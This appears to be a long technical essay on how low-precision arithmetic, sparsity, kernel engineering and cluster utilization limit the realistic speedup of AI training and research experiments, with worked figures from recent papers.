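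By 2026 Nvidia was using the 4-bit format NVFP4 for its largest models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a sparse model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion active, trained on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. At three points during training, Nvidia copied the model, switched the copy to BF16 and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit run's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies' loss, although a model trained in BF16 from the start might have done better still. Training later became unstable, but switching to BF16 did not fix it, so low precision was probably not the cause.

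The gap seems to shrink in larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap of under 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% for one with 8 billion.

Still, nobody has found a way to do without the high-precision layers at scale. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best published techniques and trained a model with 8 billion parameters entirely in 4-bit layers. Training diverged after 300 billion tokens, but it was stable when the last 15% of the network was in BF16. The loss after a trillion tokens was then less than 1.2% above that of a BF16 run. Short tests were a poor guide because the ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first.

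Nvidia's comparison of the two 4-bit formats gives a rough idea of how many extra tokens it takes to close a loss gap. After a trillion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model's loss was about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16, and 1.5% higher with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. If each percentage point multiplies the tokens needed by 1.36, closing a gap of 0.4% takes 13% more tokens, and closing a gap of 1.5% takes nearly 60% more.

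That penalty was measured on a single model, and it may be smaller when measured by benchmark scores. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), switching from 4-bit to 8-bit arithmetic late in training improved the loss but not the benchmark scores. A developer who cares only about benchmarks might keep nearly all of the speedup.

Below four bits, all these problems get worse. A 2-bit number can take at most four values and a 1-bit number only two, while the shared scales take up a growing share of the memory. Nvidia's current chips don't have a format faster than FP4, and 6-bit arithmetic runs no faster on them than 8-bit. Even if future chips doubled their speed each time the number of bits halved, going from four bits to one, the minimum, would add only another factor of four.

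### Four times the peak, twice the speed

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) measured complete training steps of a model with 8 billion parameters on GB200s. In BF16, each GPU processed 18,812 tokens a second, an MFU of 43.6%, or about 39% if masked attention scores are left out. Nvidia's own NVFP4 software raised the rate to 27,622, 1.47 times the BF16 rate. Hu's fastest kernels reached 37,877, twice the BF16 rate, though part of that gain may come from processing more text at a time on each GPU.

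Converting numbers to 4-bit form takes time too. A kernel has to find the largest value in each block, divide by the scale, and pack the results. It often has to do this in two layouts, because the backward pass reads the same matrices in a different direction. Hu's kernels do much of this work while the data is already on the chip. The speedup from Nvidia's software is about what you would get by making 43% of the original step four times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged.

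The fastest version's final training loss was 6.5% above BF16's. Mixing outliers into their neighbours cut the gap to 2.1% and kept almost all of the speed. Nvidia's software ended 1.3% behind. Making up each percentage point takes 36% more tokens, so either of these smaller gaps would cancel nearly the whole speedup. On separate validation text, however, Nvidia's version was only 0.4% behind, which would leave a net speedup of about 1.3 times, and Hu's version with the 2.1% training gap did slightly better than BF16. Each figure comes from one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

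Attention gains even less from faster arithmetic. Hu (2026), in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, built a 4-bit version of the FlashAttention-4 forward pass that was up to 2.13 times as fast as the BF16 one on unmasked attention. But a complete training update of a model with 8 billion parameters was at most 1.14 times as fast, even with 4-bit arithmetic in the layers next to attention. In the backward pass, the core calculation took 29% less time than in BF16, but preparing its low-precision inputs took as long as the time saved.

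Hu also had to keep part of attention in 8-bit arithmetic, because every training run that used 4-bit numbers for the attention weights and values diverged. The stable version trained on 100 billion tokens across 64 GPUs, with 11% higher throughput than BF16. Its validation loss was 2.39, almost 4% higher than BF16's 2.30, and the speedup is unlikely to make up for that.

The newer B300 has 1.5 times the peak 4-bit throughput of the GB200, but it cut the forward kernel's time by only 6–8% on most of the inputs Hu compared and was slightly slower on the longest. Its small on-chip memory for intermediate results, which often leaves the matrix units idle, is no larger than the GB200's.

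In *MpFA*, Deng, Fang and Dong (2026) counted the cycles in an attention kernel for running models rather than training them. The 16-bit version took 1,707 cycles per block, including 1,024 for matrix multiplication. Doing one of the two multiplications in 4-bit arithmetic and the other in 8-bit cut the matrix work by 63%, to 384 cycles. But the rest of the work grew by 168 cycles, and the total fell by only 28%, to 1,235. With both multiplications in 4-bit arithmetic, the kernel was slower than in BF16.

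This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which limits the benefit of speeding up one part of a job:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the time that the improved part takes, and s is how much faster that part becomes. Matrix multiplication took 60% of the original kernel's time, so even if the multiplication took no time, the kernel would be only 2.5 times as fast.

*FLAMIA* (Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev, 2026) found the same problem in training kernels. Its 8-bit attention was 1.06 to 1.42 times as fast as the best existing kernel in each test, and its all-4-bit version was slower than the mostly 8-bit ones. It also found that if several tokens share a scale, a later token can change the rounded values of earlier ones, which leaks information about the text the network should be predicting. A model trained with such a kernel had a lower loss when tested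 with the same kernel, but did worse with exact attention.

### The limit and a realistic figure

The hard limit for a fixed set of chips is

maximum speedup = (1 ÷ current MFU) × (fastest format's peak ÷ current format's peak)

A run at 40% MFU in 16-bit arithmetic has these limits:

| Chip | Fastest format | Its peak relative to 16-bit | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8-bit | 2× | 5× |
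| GB200 | 4-bit | 4× | 10× |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 6× | 15× |

The calculation assumes that every operation runs in the shortest format and that no chip waits or slows down. If 15% of the matrix work has to stay in BF16 instead, the GB200's limit falls from 10 to 6.9. Power limits, communication and work outside the matrix units lower it further.

Raising MFU from 40% to MegaScale's 55%, the best figure in the earlier table, would make a run 1.4 times as fast. Switching to 4-bit arithmetic has made whole training steps 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Together, these would give a speedup of 2 to 2.8 times, but that is optimistic. Faster arithmetic leaves less computation time to overlap with communication, and training needs extra tokens to recover the accuracy lost at lower precision. A realistic speedup for a well-run 16-bit cluster is therefore about 2 times, or perhaps 3 if everything goes well.

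Developers who already train in 8-bit arithmetic have less to gain. If they run a GB200 at 40% of its 8-bit peak, the most they could gain is a fivefold speedup, and the practical gain is probably less than twofold.

### Twenty times or two?

Estimates of how much systems work has contributed so far differ by a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, originally put the speedup at up to 20 times. A commenter objected that in published data from Megatron-LM to Llama 4, utilization had varied by less than a factor of two, so the gain in large runs was about 2 times. Byrnes accepted the utilization figures and revised the essay in February 2026. It now allows for a speedup of perhaps 20 times over an early, careless implementation on the same hardware, and perhaps 3 times over one that engineers have already been improving for months. Byrnes argues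 that both gains have a ceiling, so they can't keep growing exponentially.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. If a tuned run reaches 40% MFU, a run 20 times slower is at 2%, which can easily happen by accident. An A100's ordinary units are a sixteenth as fast as its matrix units, so a program that never uses the matrix units can't exceed about 6% of the peak. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, scattering a job's 512 GPUs across a congested network can slow it down by another factor of two to three.

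No serious developer starts a large run from there, so the commenter's figure is closer to what a frontier lab could gain. The commenter also pointed out that speedups of different components don't multiply. If attention takes 30% of a step, making it three times as fast speeds up the step by a factor of only 1.25. Byrnes's own estimate from a real example is also small. Nanochat, a compact open training program, can train a model that matches GPT-2 for about $73, while the original cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Byrnes guesses that better optimization for the hardware accounts for a factor of 2.5 in that 600-fold drop.

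But the commenter's method misses a lot of engineering work, because MFU measures utilization against a peak that keeps rising. Suppose a training step takes 100 milliseconds and its arithmetic would take 40 at the chip's peak speed, so MFU is 40%. If a new chip doubles the peak and changes nothing else, the arithmetic needs 20 milliseconds, the other 60 remain, and MFU drops to 25%. To get back to 40%, engineers have to cut those 60 milliseconds to 30. The published MFU is then the same as before, even though they have halved the time lost to delays.

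In absolute terms, each chip now does far more useful work. Megatron-LM's 30% of a V100 was about 38 trillion FLOP/s. Llama 3.1 got 400 trillion from each of 16,384 H100s. Beam's 21% is about 470 trillion per B300, more than Llama 3.1 got per chip at twice the utilization. Larger clusters also add communication, so holding MFU steady as they grow takes still more engineering. When the chips stay the same, however, no new inefficiency appears, so an automated researcher with a fixed cluster can gain the remaining factor of two or three only once.

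Forecasters who track hardware and software separately risk counting this work twice. In one of Byrnes's examples, a company buys chips that support a shorter number format, and its staff adapt the training method to that format, which cuts costs by a factor of 1.3. The staff's work is useful, but the saving also shows up as cheaper hardware, because the new chips offer more FLOP/s per dollar. Hu's fastest 4-bit run doubled the speed, and that gain can be counted in two ways. If utilization is measured against the GB200's 16-bit peak, the hardware stayed the same and the whole gain came from better software. Using the 4-bit peak instead, the hardware became four times as fast and utilization fell from 44% to 22%. A forecaster who combines the twofold software gain from the first method with the fourfold hardware gain from the second will get an eightfold speedup instead of a twofold one.

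## Why do many methods that cut arithmetic fail to save time?

A method that removes operations saves time only if the chip can carry out the remaining ones about as fast as before, and often it can't. CycleMLP-B1, an image-recognition network, needs half as many operations as the older ResNet50. On an Intel processor it took 116 milliseconds per image and ResNet50 took 73, as Chen, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *Run, Don't Walk*, point out. The relation behind this is

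speedup = (old operations ÷ new operations) × (new FLOP/s ÷ old FLOP/s)

CycleMLP-B1 scores 2 on the first factor and only 0.31 on the second, so its "speedup" is 0.63.

A method that cuts arithmetic may also make the chip do the remaining arithmetic more slowly. The method may do less arithmetic per byte, which leaves the chip waiting for memory. It may need scattered numbers, while memory delivers them in contiguous chunks. If the matrix units don't support its pattern, the work must run on the ordinary units, which are 16 times slower on an A100. Small kernels also take time to launch, and spreading work over several chips adds communication.

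### Depthwise convolutions, worked through to time

Image networks use convolutions, which compute each output value from a small patch of the input, usually 3 by 3, across all channels (the layers of numbers that describe the image). A depthwise convolution uses only one channel for each output value, so with 96 channels it needs 96 times fewer operations.

The amount of data hardly changes. Both kinds of convolution move at least eight bytes per output, since they read one 32-bit number and write another. The ordinary convolution performs 2 × 9 × 96 = 1,728 operations per output, or 216 per byte, while the depthwise one performs 18, or 2.25 per byte.

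Chen and colleagues timed stacks of ten such layers on an Nvidia 2080 Ti. The ordinary layers processed 3,010 images a second, and the depthwise layers processed 11,940. The depthwise layers needed 96 times less arithmetic but ran only four times as fast, because the GPU did that arithmetic at 1/24 of the rate.

Even that overstates the benefit, because swapping in depthwise layers greatly reduces accuracy. Designers compensate by adding channels, and one common design uses six times as many. If the time grows in proportion, the depthwise layers take 0.50 milliseconds, which is longer than the layers they replaced took.

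Some designers have therefore put arithmetic back in. In *EfficientNetV2* (2021), replacing depthwise convolutions with ordinary ones in a network's early layers made it train faster, though replacing them everywhere slowed it down. *Beyond MACs* (2026) likewise found that blocks with more operations were often faster. However, some of the lost speed was due to poor code. In *Does Form Follow Function?* (2021), better use of a processor's cache sped up one type of depthwise network by about 520%.

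### Zeros in the wrong places

Pruning sets a network's least useful parameters to zero so that a chip could in principle skip them. Language models tolerate only moderate pruning. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. With the better of two pruning methods, its perplexity rose from 5.47 to 6.88 when half the parameters were removed, and to 68.8 when 70% were removed.

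When 50% of the parameters are zero, GPUs gain little or nothing from skipping them. The remaining parameters lie in irregular positions, and recording those positions can take as much memory as the parameters themselves. *Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning* (Gale, Zaharia and colleagues, 2020) describes kernels that reached 27% of a V100's 32-bit peak and beat ordinary multiplication once 71% of the entries were zero. This is about what the speedup formula predicts, since a kernel running at 27% of the usual rate has to skip 73% of the work to break even. But that comparison used 32-bit arithmetic, which doesn't use the V100's matrix units. A kernel confined to an A100's ordinary units would have to skip 94% of the operations to match the peak speed of the matrix units.

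Lu and colleagues say their kernel is the first to run faster than ordinary multiplication at 50% on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory. It does so when a model generates text for 16 or 32 users at once, because loading parameters is then the bottleneck and a compressed matrix loads faster. It is slower than ordinary multiplication on large batches, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, as it is in most of training.

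Nvidia addressed this by building support for a restricted kind of sparsity into the chip. In the 2:4 pattern, at least two of every four consecutive parameters must be zero. The chip stores the other two along with their positions, which takes 36 bits instead of 64 in 16-bit arithmetic. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) reports that this doubles the A100's peak from 312 to 624 trillion FLOP/s, and that large multiplications run almost twice as fast.

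The restriction hurts accuracy. The same Llama model's perplexity rises to 11.3 under the 2:4 rule, against 6.88 when pruning can remove any half of the parameters. Nvidia's recipe recovers accuracy by training the network, pruning it and then repeating the whole training. That can be worthwhile for a model that will serve users for months, but it doubles the amount of training.

Using the pattern during training is a problem because the backward pass multiplies by the transposed matrix, in which rows become columns. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that the zeros then no longer fit the pattern the hardware supports. For example, if every row of a 4-by-4 matrix is (5, 7, 0, 0), each row fits the pattern, but the first row of the transpose is (5, 5, 5, 5), which does not.

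Irregular zeros save more time on other hardware. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) reports that a pruned Llama model ran up to 2.5 times as fast on an ordinary processor with 70% of its parameters removed, and about four times as fast with 90% removed.

### Approximate attention against an exact kernel

The amount of arithmetic in attention grows with the square of the input's length, and researchers have proposed many approximations for which it grows more slowly. Reformer hashes tokens into groups and compares only those in the same group. Longformer compares each token mainly with its neighbours, and Linformer compresses all the keys and values into a shorter list. Dao and colleagues timed these methods on an A100 against FlashAttention, which computes every attention score. The table gives the combined time for the forward and backward passes in milliseconds.

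| Method | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard exact attention | 2.35 | 8.29 | 124 | out of memory |
| FlashAttention (exact) | 0.95 | 2.55 | 37.5 | 148 |
| Reformer | 14.6 | 28.7 | 116 | 238 |
| Longformer | 2.51 | 3.10 | 22.5 | 60.4 |
| Linformer | 1.55 | 1.60 | 8.0 | 15.7 |
| OpenAI's block-sparse attention | 3.71 | 5.44 | 39.2 | not supported |
| Block-sparse FlashAttention | 0.45 | 0.89 | 4.1 | 7.6 |

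Reformer was slower than exact FlashAttention at every length it could handle. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, attributes this to the overhead of hashing. Longformer took as long on 128 tokens as on 512, which suggests that fixed costs such as kernel launches dominated on short inputs. Longformer became faster than FlashAttention somewhere between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, but a faster exact kernel would push that crossover to longer inputs. FlashAttention-2 roughly doubled FlashAttention's speed, which would bring the exact method down to about 19 milliseconds at 4,096 tokens, faster than Longformer.

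Linformer remained clearly faster than exact attention on long inputs, so an approximation can save time. But the network also has to learn as well with the approximation as it does with exact attention.

### Fewer multiplications

Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices normally takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications and 18 additions. The entries can themselves be large matrices, so applying the method once to a big matrix multiplication removes an eighth of the multiplications.

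Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 1.11 milliseconds at an H100's peak speed. Strassen's method cuts that by 0.14 milliseconds but requires 18 additions of quarter-size matrices. Each addition reads two of these matrices from memory and writes a third, moving about 100 million bytes in all. The 18 additions together move 1.8 billion bytes, which takes 0.54 milliseconds, so the total time rises from 1.11 to 1.51 milliseconds.

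The time saved grows with the cube of the matrix size, while the time spent on additions grows with its square, so large enough matrices do benefit. On these figures, the break-even size is about 32,000 by 32,000. A kernel that performs some additions while loading the data would lower it. Very low precision is also a problem, because sums often fall between the available values. FP4 can represent 4 and 1 exactly, for example, but their sum, 5, has to be rounded to 4 or 6.

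Using Strassen's method twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64, and mathematicians did not improve on that for half a century. Two AI systems from Google DeepMind then found methods that need fewer. AlphaTensor found one with 47 for arithmetic on single bits in 2022, and AlphaEvolve found one with 48 for complex numbers in 2025. But going from 49 to 48 saves only 2% of the multiplications, and a few extra additions can easily cancel that saving.

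When DeepMind rewarded AlphaTensor for measured speed, it found algorithms that multiplied large matrices 10–20% faster than the usual ones on a V100 and on Google's own chips. Such methods work better on older hardware. For 32-bit arithmetic on a V100's ordinary units, which are slow relative to its memory, Strassen's method starts saving time at a matrix size of only about 3,800.

### When the saving becomes real

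The methods in the last two rows of the attention table both skip whole blocks of scores, with the same setting for how much to skip. Compared with computing every score at 4,096 tokens, OpenAI's older kernel was slower, while the FlashAttention version was nine times as fast. Skipping in blocks suits a GPU because each remaining block is a small dense multiplication that the matrix units can handle.

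DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used the same principle in its 2025 method, Native Sparse Attention. The network learns which blocks of earlier tokens matter, and several attention heads share each choice, so the chip can load each chosen block from memory once for all of them. On inputs of 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek reported that the forward pass ran nine times as fast as a FlashAttention-2 kernel and the backward pass six times as fast.

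Block size matters for parameters too. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested a compressed layer from a small Llama model. A custom kernel ran it 1.49 times as fast as the original layer with 16-by-16 blocks and 2.33 times as fast with 64-by-64 blocks. The standard PyTorch kernel was slower than the original at every block size. The zeros were placed at random, so the test measured speed but not accuracy.

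Mixture-of-experts models are the most successful example of saving time by cutting arithmetic. Each expert is a small dense network that keeps a chip's matrix units busy if enough tokens arrive at once. Each 16-bit parameter takes two bytes to load and is used in two operations per token, so an expert processing T tokens performs about T operations per byte. An H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its matrix units busy. If every token uses 8 of 256 experts, each expert receives an average of one thirty-second of the tokens, so keeping them all busy takes a batch of about 9,400 tokens. Popular experts also receive more than their share of tokens, leaving the other chips idle until they finish.

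Moving tokens between chips can take even longer. In DeepSeek's V3 model of late 2024, each token is a list of 7,168 numbers, and each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers. Running one expert on one token takes 88 million operations, which would take 0.09 microseconds at an H100's 16-bit peak. Sending the token to another chip and the result back in 16-bit numbers would move 28,672 bytes. Over a network link of 50 billion bytes a second, that would take 0.57 microseconds, more than six times as long as the computation.

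DeepSeek removed much of this overhead. It sent each token to at most four servers and used the faster links inside each server to reach the individual experts. It sent tokens to their experts in 8-bit form and scheduled the transfers for one batch during the computation for another. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million GPU-hours. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 340 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak. Llama 3.1, a dense model, reached 38–43% without the 8-bit arithmetic that sped up V3. Sparse models don't get this efficiency automatically, as Beam's 21% shows.

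### The hardware lottery

These cases raise the possibility that researchers have rejected good ideas because they ran badly on the available chips. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses that term for when an idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep learning. Most of the components of deep learning existed by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at large matrix multiplications. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another group did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

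Hooker worries that specialized chips now make it more expensive to try anything unusual. For example, capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognizing objects from different angles, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. More recently, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with as few as one nonzero parameter in 1,000, because such models are easier for people to understand. They call these models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and doubt that sparse models will ever match the best ones.

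Hooker admits that nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea, such as capsule networks, would have succeeded on different chips or might have failed anyway. Hardware can also adapt, and *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to create a market for chips that don't exist yet by developing methods for them. Hooker predicted that chips or specialized kernels would support irregular pruning within a few generations. Six years later, the prediction has only partly come true. Chips support the 2:4 pattern, and irregular zeros save time on GPUs mainly when a model generates text.

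The choice of measure can also make the wrong method look better. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) shows that models rank differently depending on whether researchers compare parameters, operations or speed. EfficientNets, a family of image networks, were among the best for accuracy per operation, but Swin Transformers were best for accuracy at a given speed. Splitting a matrix into smaller factors can remove 75% of the operations and still take longer, because GPUs run one large multiplication more efficiently than several small ones.

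Measured time can also mislead, since a slow result may reflect an untuned kernel. Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting all the measures. A developer with a fixed stock of chips ultimately cares about time on those chips, but operation counts show which slow methods might deserve a better kernel.

### What cheap kernels change

Until recently, it took a lot of work to find out whether a slow method was worth a custom GPU kernel. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench*, a test of whether language models can write such kernels, describes a hypothetical researcher whose new form of attention should be 30% more efficient. The prototype runs five times slower than normal attention, and the researcher has to spend weeks writing kernels before the comparison is fair. If an AI system can write those kernels cheaply, researchers can test a good idea fairly without an expert's help.

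That removes the software half of the lottery, which can be large: at 4,096 tokens, the two block-sparse attention kernels differed in speed by a factor of more than nine. The hardware half remains. In 16-bit arithmetic, a depthwise convolution does 4.5 operations per byte, so an H100's memory bandwidth limits it to about 15 trillion FLOP/s, 1.5% of the chip's peak, however good the kernel is. Fusing the convolution with neighbouring layers could help. But no kernel can make the matrix units skip zeros in arbitrary positions. A new chip design could, but Hooker estimates that one would cost $30–80 million and take two to three years.

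Making kernels easier to write therefore helps most with methods that already consist of large dense pieces but lack good code. It also helps an automated researcher score its ideas. Dehghani and colleagues warn that an automated search can use a great deal of computation finding impractical designs if it measures efficiency the wrong way. EfficientNets came partly from a search that aimed for few operations, and they run more slowly than some other networks with the same number of operations. A search that timed rough prototypes would instead discard ideas that only needed a better kernel. An AI system that can write a good kernel for each promising candidate can compare their speeds fairly.

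## Do research experiments waste more hardware than flagship runs?

A flagship run is the large training run that produces a released model. Exploratory runs are the smaller experiments that come before it, and automated researchers depend on them. Exploratory runs probably waste more hardware than flagship runs, although no leading lab has published a direct comparison. Some of the idle time is deliberate, because researchers may prefer getting a result quickly to keeping the whole cluster busy.

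### Three measures that are easy to confuse

Allocation is the share of a cluster's chips that the scheduler has assigned to jobs. Busy time, which monitoring tools call "GPU utilization", is the share of time that a GPU is running any kernel. MFU is the useful arithmetic a chip does as a share of its peak.

Suppose a scheduler has assigned 90 of a cluster's 100 GPUs. Each assigned GPU runs kernels half the time, and during that time it does useful arithmetic at 30% of its peak rate. Allocation is then 90%, busy time is 50%, and the jobs' MFU is 15%. The whole cluster does 13.5% of the arithmetic it could.

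A GPU counts as busy even when a kernel occupies only one of its cores. On an H100, which has 132 cores, such a kernel can't exceed 1% of the chip's peak. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats its busy-time figures as upper bounds.

### What the cluster studies found

Jeon and colleagues studied Philly, a service on which Microsoft's teams trained models for tasks such as image and speech recognition. Over 75 days in late 2017, it handled 96,260 jobs on thousands of GPUs, and the GPUs assigned to jobs were busy 52% of the time. Busy time also averaged 52% for jobs on one GPU, but only 40% for jobs on 16, which lose time exchanging data between servers. When a 16-GPU job was spread over eight servers that it shared with other jobs, the average fell to 29%.

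Many of those busy hours produced nothing that anyone kept. Users stopped 13.5% of the jobs and another 17.2% failed, and together these jobs used 55% of the GPU time. Successful jobs often ran longer than they needed to. Among those that recorded their loss, about three quarters came within 0.1% of their lowest loss in the first 40% of training.

Philly's data is from 2017 and may not represent modern clusters, as *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) points out. A later Microsoft study, *An Empirical Study on Low GPU Utilization of Deep Learning Jobs* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2024), examined 400 completed jobs from August 2021 for causes of low utilization and found 706 separate problems. Slow transfers between main memory and the GPU made up 28% of them and badly chosen batch sizes 26%. Another 16% came from inefficient ways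 of saving checkpoints, the copies of a model from which a job can restart.

Small changes to the code or scripts could fix 85% of the problems. In tests, the fixes made training jobs for BERT, an older language model, up to 7.5 times as fast. But Gao and colleagues chose only jobs whose GPUs were busy half the time or less, so their study doesn't show how common these problems are across all jobs.

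GPUs can be much busier in clusters that only develop language models. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of 2023 on 4,704 A100s at Shanghai AI Laboratory. Median busy time was 97% in one of its two clusters and 99% in the other. The lab's models were all similar transformers, and it had built one training system that included FlashAttention and other optimizations. An experiment that uses such a system gets most of the flagship run's engineering without extra work.

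In the newer of the two clusters, pretraining was 3% of the jobs and took 94% of the GPU time. Evaluation jobs, which test a model on benchmarks, were 93% of the jobs and took 0.8% of the time. One of these, on a set of programming problems called HumanEval, used the GPU for only about half its running time. The rest went to loading the model, preparing data and running the programs the model had written. If every evaluation job left the GPU idle for half its running time, the cluster would lose only 0.4% of its GPU time, so waste in small jobs matters to a lab's total only if those jobs take up a large share of its GPU time.

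More recent evidence is thin. *Underutilization in Research GPU Clusters* (2026) finds that low utilization is still widespread in industry and academia, and attributes this to recurring patterns in code and job scripts that users rarely notice. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), based on two of Meta's clusters, is mainly about failures, from faulty hardware to problems in the training software. Clusters that train flagship models can also have low utilization. Parekh's 2026 newsletter post *AI* repeats a report that xAI's Colossus 1 ran at 11% utilization while training the company's Grok models.

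### Why experiments leave chips idle

Small models leave much of a large chip's capacity unused. A layer that multiplies 2,048 tokens by a 512-by-512 parameter matrix needs 1.07 billion operations, which take 1.1 microseconds at an H100's 16-bit peak. If launching each kernel takes five microseconds, the chip is idle most of the time between launches and can't exceed about 22% of its peak. A layer 32 times as wide needs about 1,000 times as much arithmetic for the same tokens, so the launch time hardly matters. A larger batch would keep the chip busier with the small model, but it would also change how much the model learns per token.

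Short jobs also spend a larger share of their time on setup. The median job in both Shanghai clusters lasted two minutes. A job that loads data for one minute and computes for one minute wastes half its GPU time, while a minute of loading is a negligible part of a two-month run. During debugging, a GPU may sit idle while the researcher it is assigned to reads an error message.

New designs also lack tuned kernels, so a prototype may run several times slower than it needs to.

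Queueing wastes chips before a job starts. When two thirds of Philly's GPUs were in use, fewer than 4.5% of its servers were empty. The free GPUs were scattered among partly occupied servers, so a job that needed whole servers had to wait even though a third of the GPUs were idle. Jeon and colleagues attribute about 80% of waiting time to this fragmentation.

### How much compute goes to experiments

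Flagship runs account for a minority of research computing at the few companies with usable figures. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. Its estimates for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3% over roughly the following year. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

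The OpenAI figure is rough. Epoch AI put the company's R&D compute spending at about $5 billion. It estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, by assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The low values together give $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion, which is still only 24% of the R&D total.

Anthropic has published less about this split. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, covers how the company allocates compute, but the main figures are for safety research and don't show how much went to experiments. In one week of July, about 6% of the compute for AI R&D went to safety research, according to 吕's *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (2026). Within the R&D that AI systems drove, the share was about 12%. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*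 (2026) adds that the company considers these estimates conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every workload by type and GPU-hours. Such a log could show what share of a company's GPU-hours goes to experiments, but not how efficiently those experiments use the hardware, because an hour at 5% MFU counts the same as an hour at 50%.

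Denain and Wu's percentages have the same limitation because they measure spending. They expect experiments to have lower MFU than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. If the final run accounts for 10% of spending and reaches 40% MFU, while everything else averages 20% (an illustrative figure), the final run does 18% of the arithmetic.

In this example, a 10% speedup of the final run would save about 1% of the R&D budget. Raising MFU on everything else from 20% to 40% would double the computation available for research. In Tadepalli's model, that would make progress about 37% faster with the same labour. This gain is capped too, because the hardware's peak throughput limits experiments as well as flagship runs.

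### When a small run is worth tuning

The economics of tuning explain why experiments might have kept this slack. Tuning pays for itself when

cost of tuning < cost of one run × share of the cost saved × number of runs that benefit

Suppose a week of an engineer's time costs $10,000. Cutting the cost of a $100 million run by 10% saves $10 million, a thousand times the cost of the week. The same cut on a $500 experiment saves $50. If an AI agent can do the tuning for $30, tuning the small experiment saves $20 overall. The table gives the cheapest single run that is worth tuning.

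| Share of the cost saved | Engineer ($10,000) | AI agent ($30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $500,000 | $1,500 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $300 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $60 |

Failed attempts raise the cost of using an agent. If only one attempt in five produces a correct and faster program, each success costs $150, and a 10% saving pays off only on runs that cost more than $1,500. Test runs on the GPU and checks that the new code is correct add to the cost.

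Fixing an inefficiency saves more when the fix can be reused across runs, whether an engineer or an agent finds it. Researchers often run the same experiment many times with different settings, and Gao and colleagues point out that such runs tend to share the same inefficiencies. If 200 runs at $500 each have the same flaw, a fix that cuts their cost by 10% saves $10,000. That only covers the cost of an engineer finding it, but an agent that finds it for $30 saves nearly the full amount.

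Large labs have a strong incentive to tune the code that all their experiments share. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Saving 1% of that would be worth about $100 million a quarter, enough to pay for a large team of engineers. The most neglected code is therefore probably the code that only a few experiments use, such as an unusual layer or a new way of preparing data. An engineer couldn't justify spending a week on tuning it, but an agent might be able to do so for less than the experiment costs.

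### Fast answers or full chips

Low utilization isn't always a mistake. The fuller a cluster is, the longer a new job has to wait for a chip. For a single machine whose jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the standard queueing formula is

average wait ÷ average job length = u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the machine is in use. If jobs average one hour, the wait is one hour at 50% use, nine hours at 90% and 19 hours at 95%. Waits are shorter in a cluster where any of many machines can take the next job, but they still climb steeply as the cluster fills up.

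Suppose a researcher needs the result of each one-hour experiment to design the next. At 50% hardware use, each experiment takes two hours including the wait, so the researcher can complete 12 in a day. At 90% use, each takes ten hours, so the researcher can complete only two or three. The hardware does 1.8 times as much computation at 90% use, but each line of research moves at a fifth of the speed.

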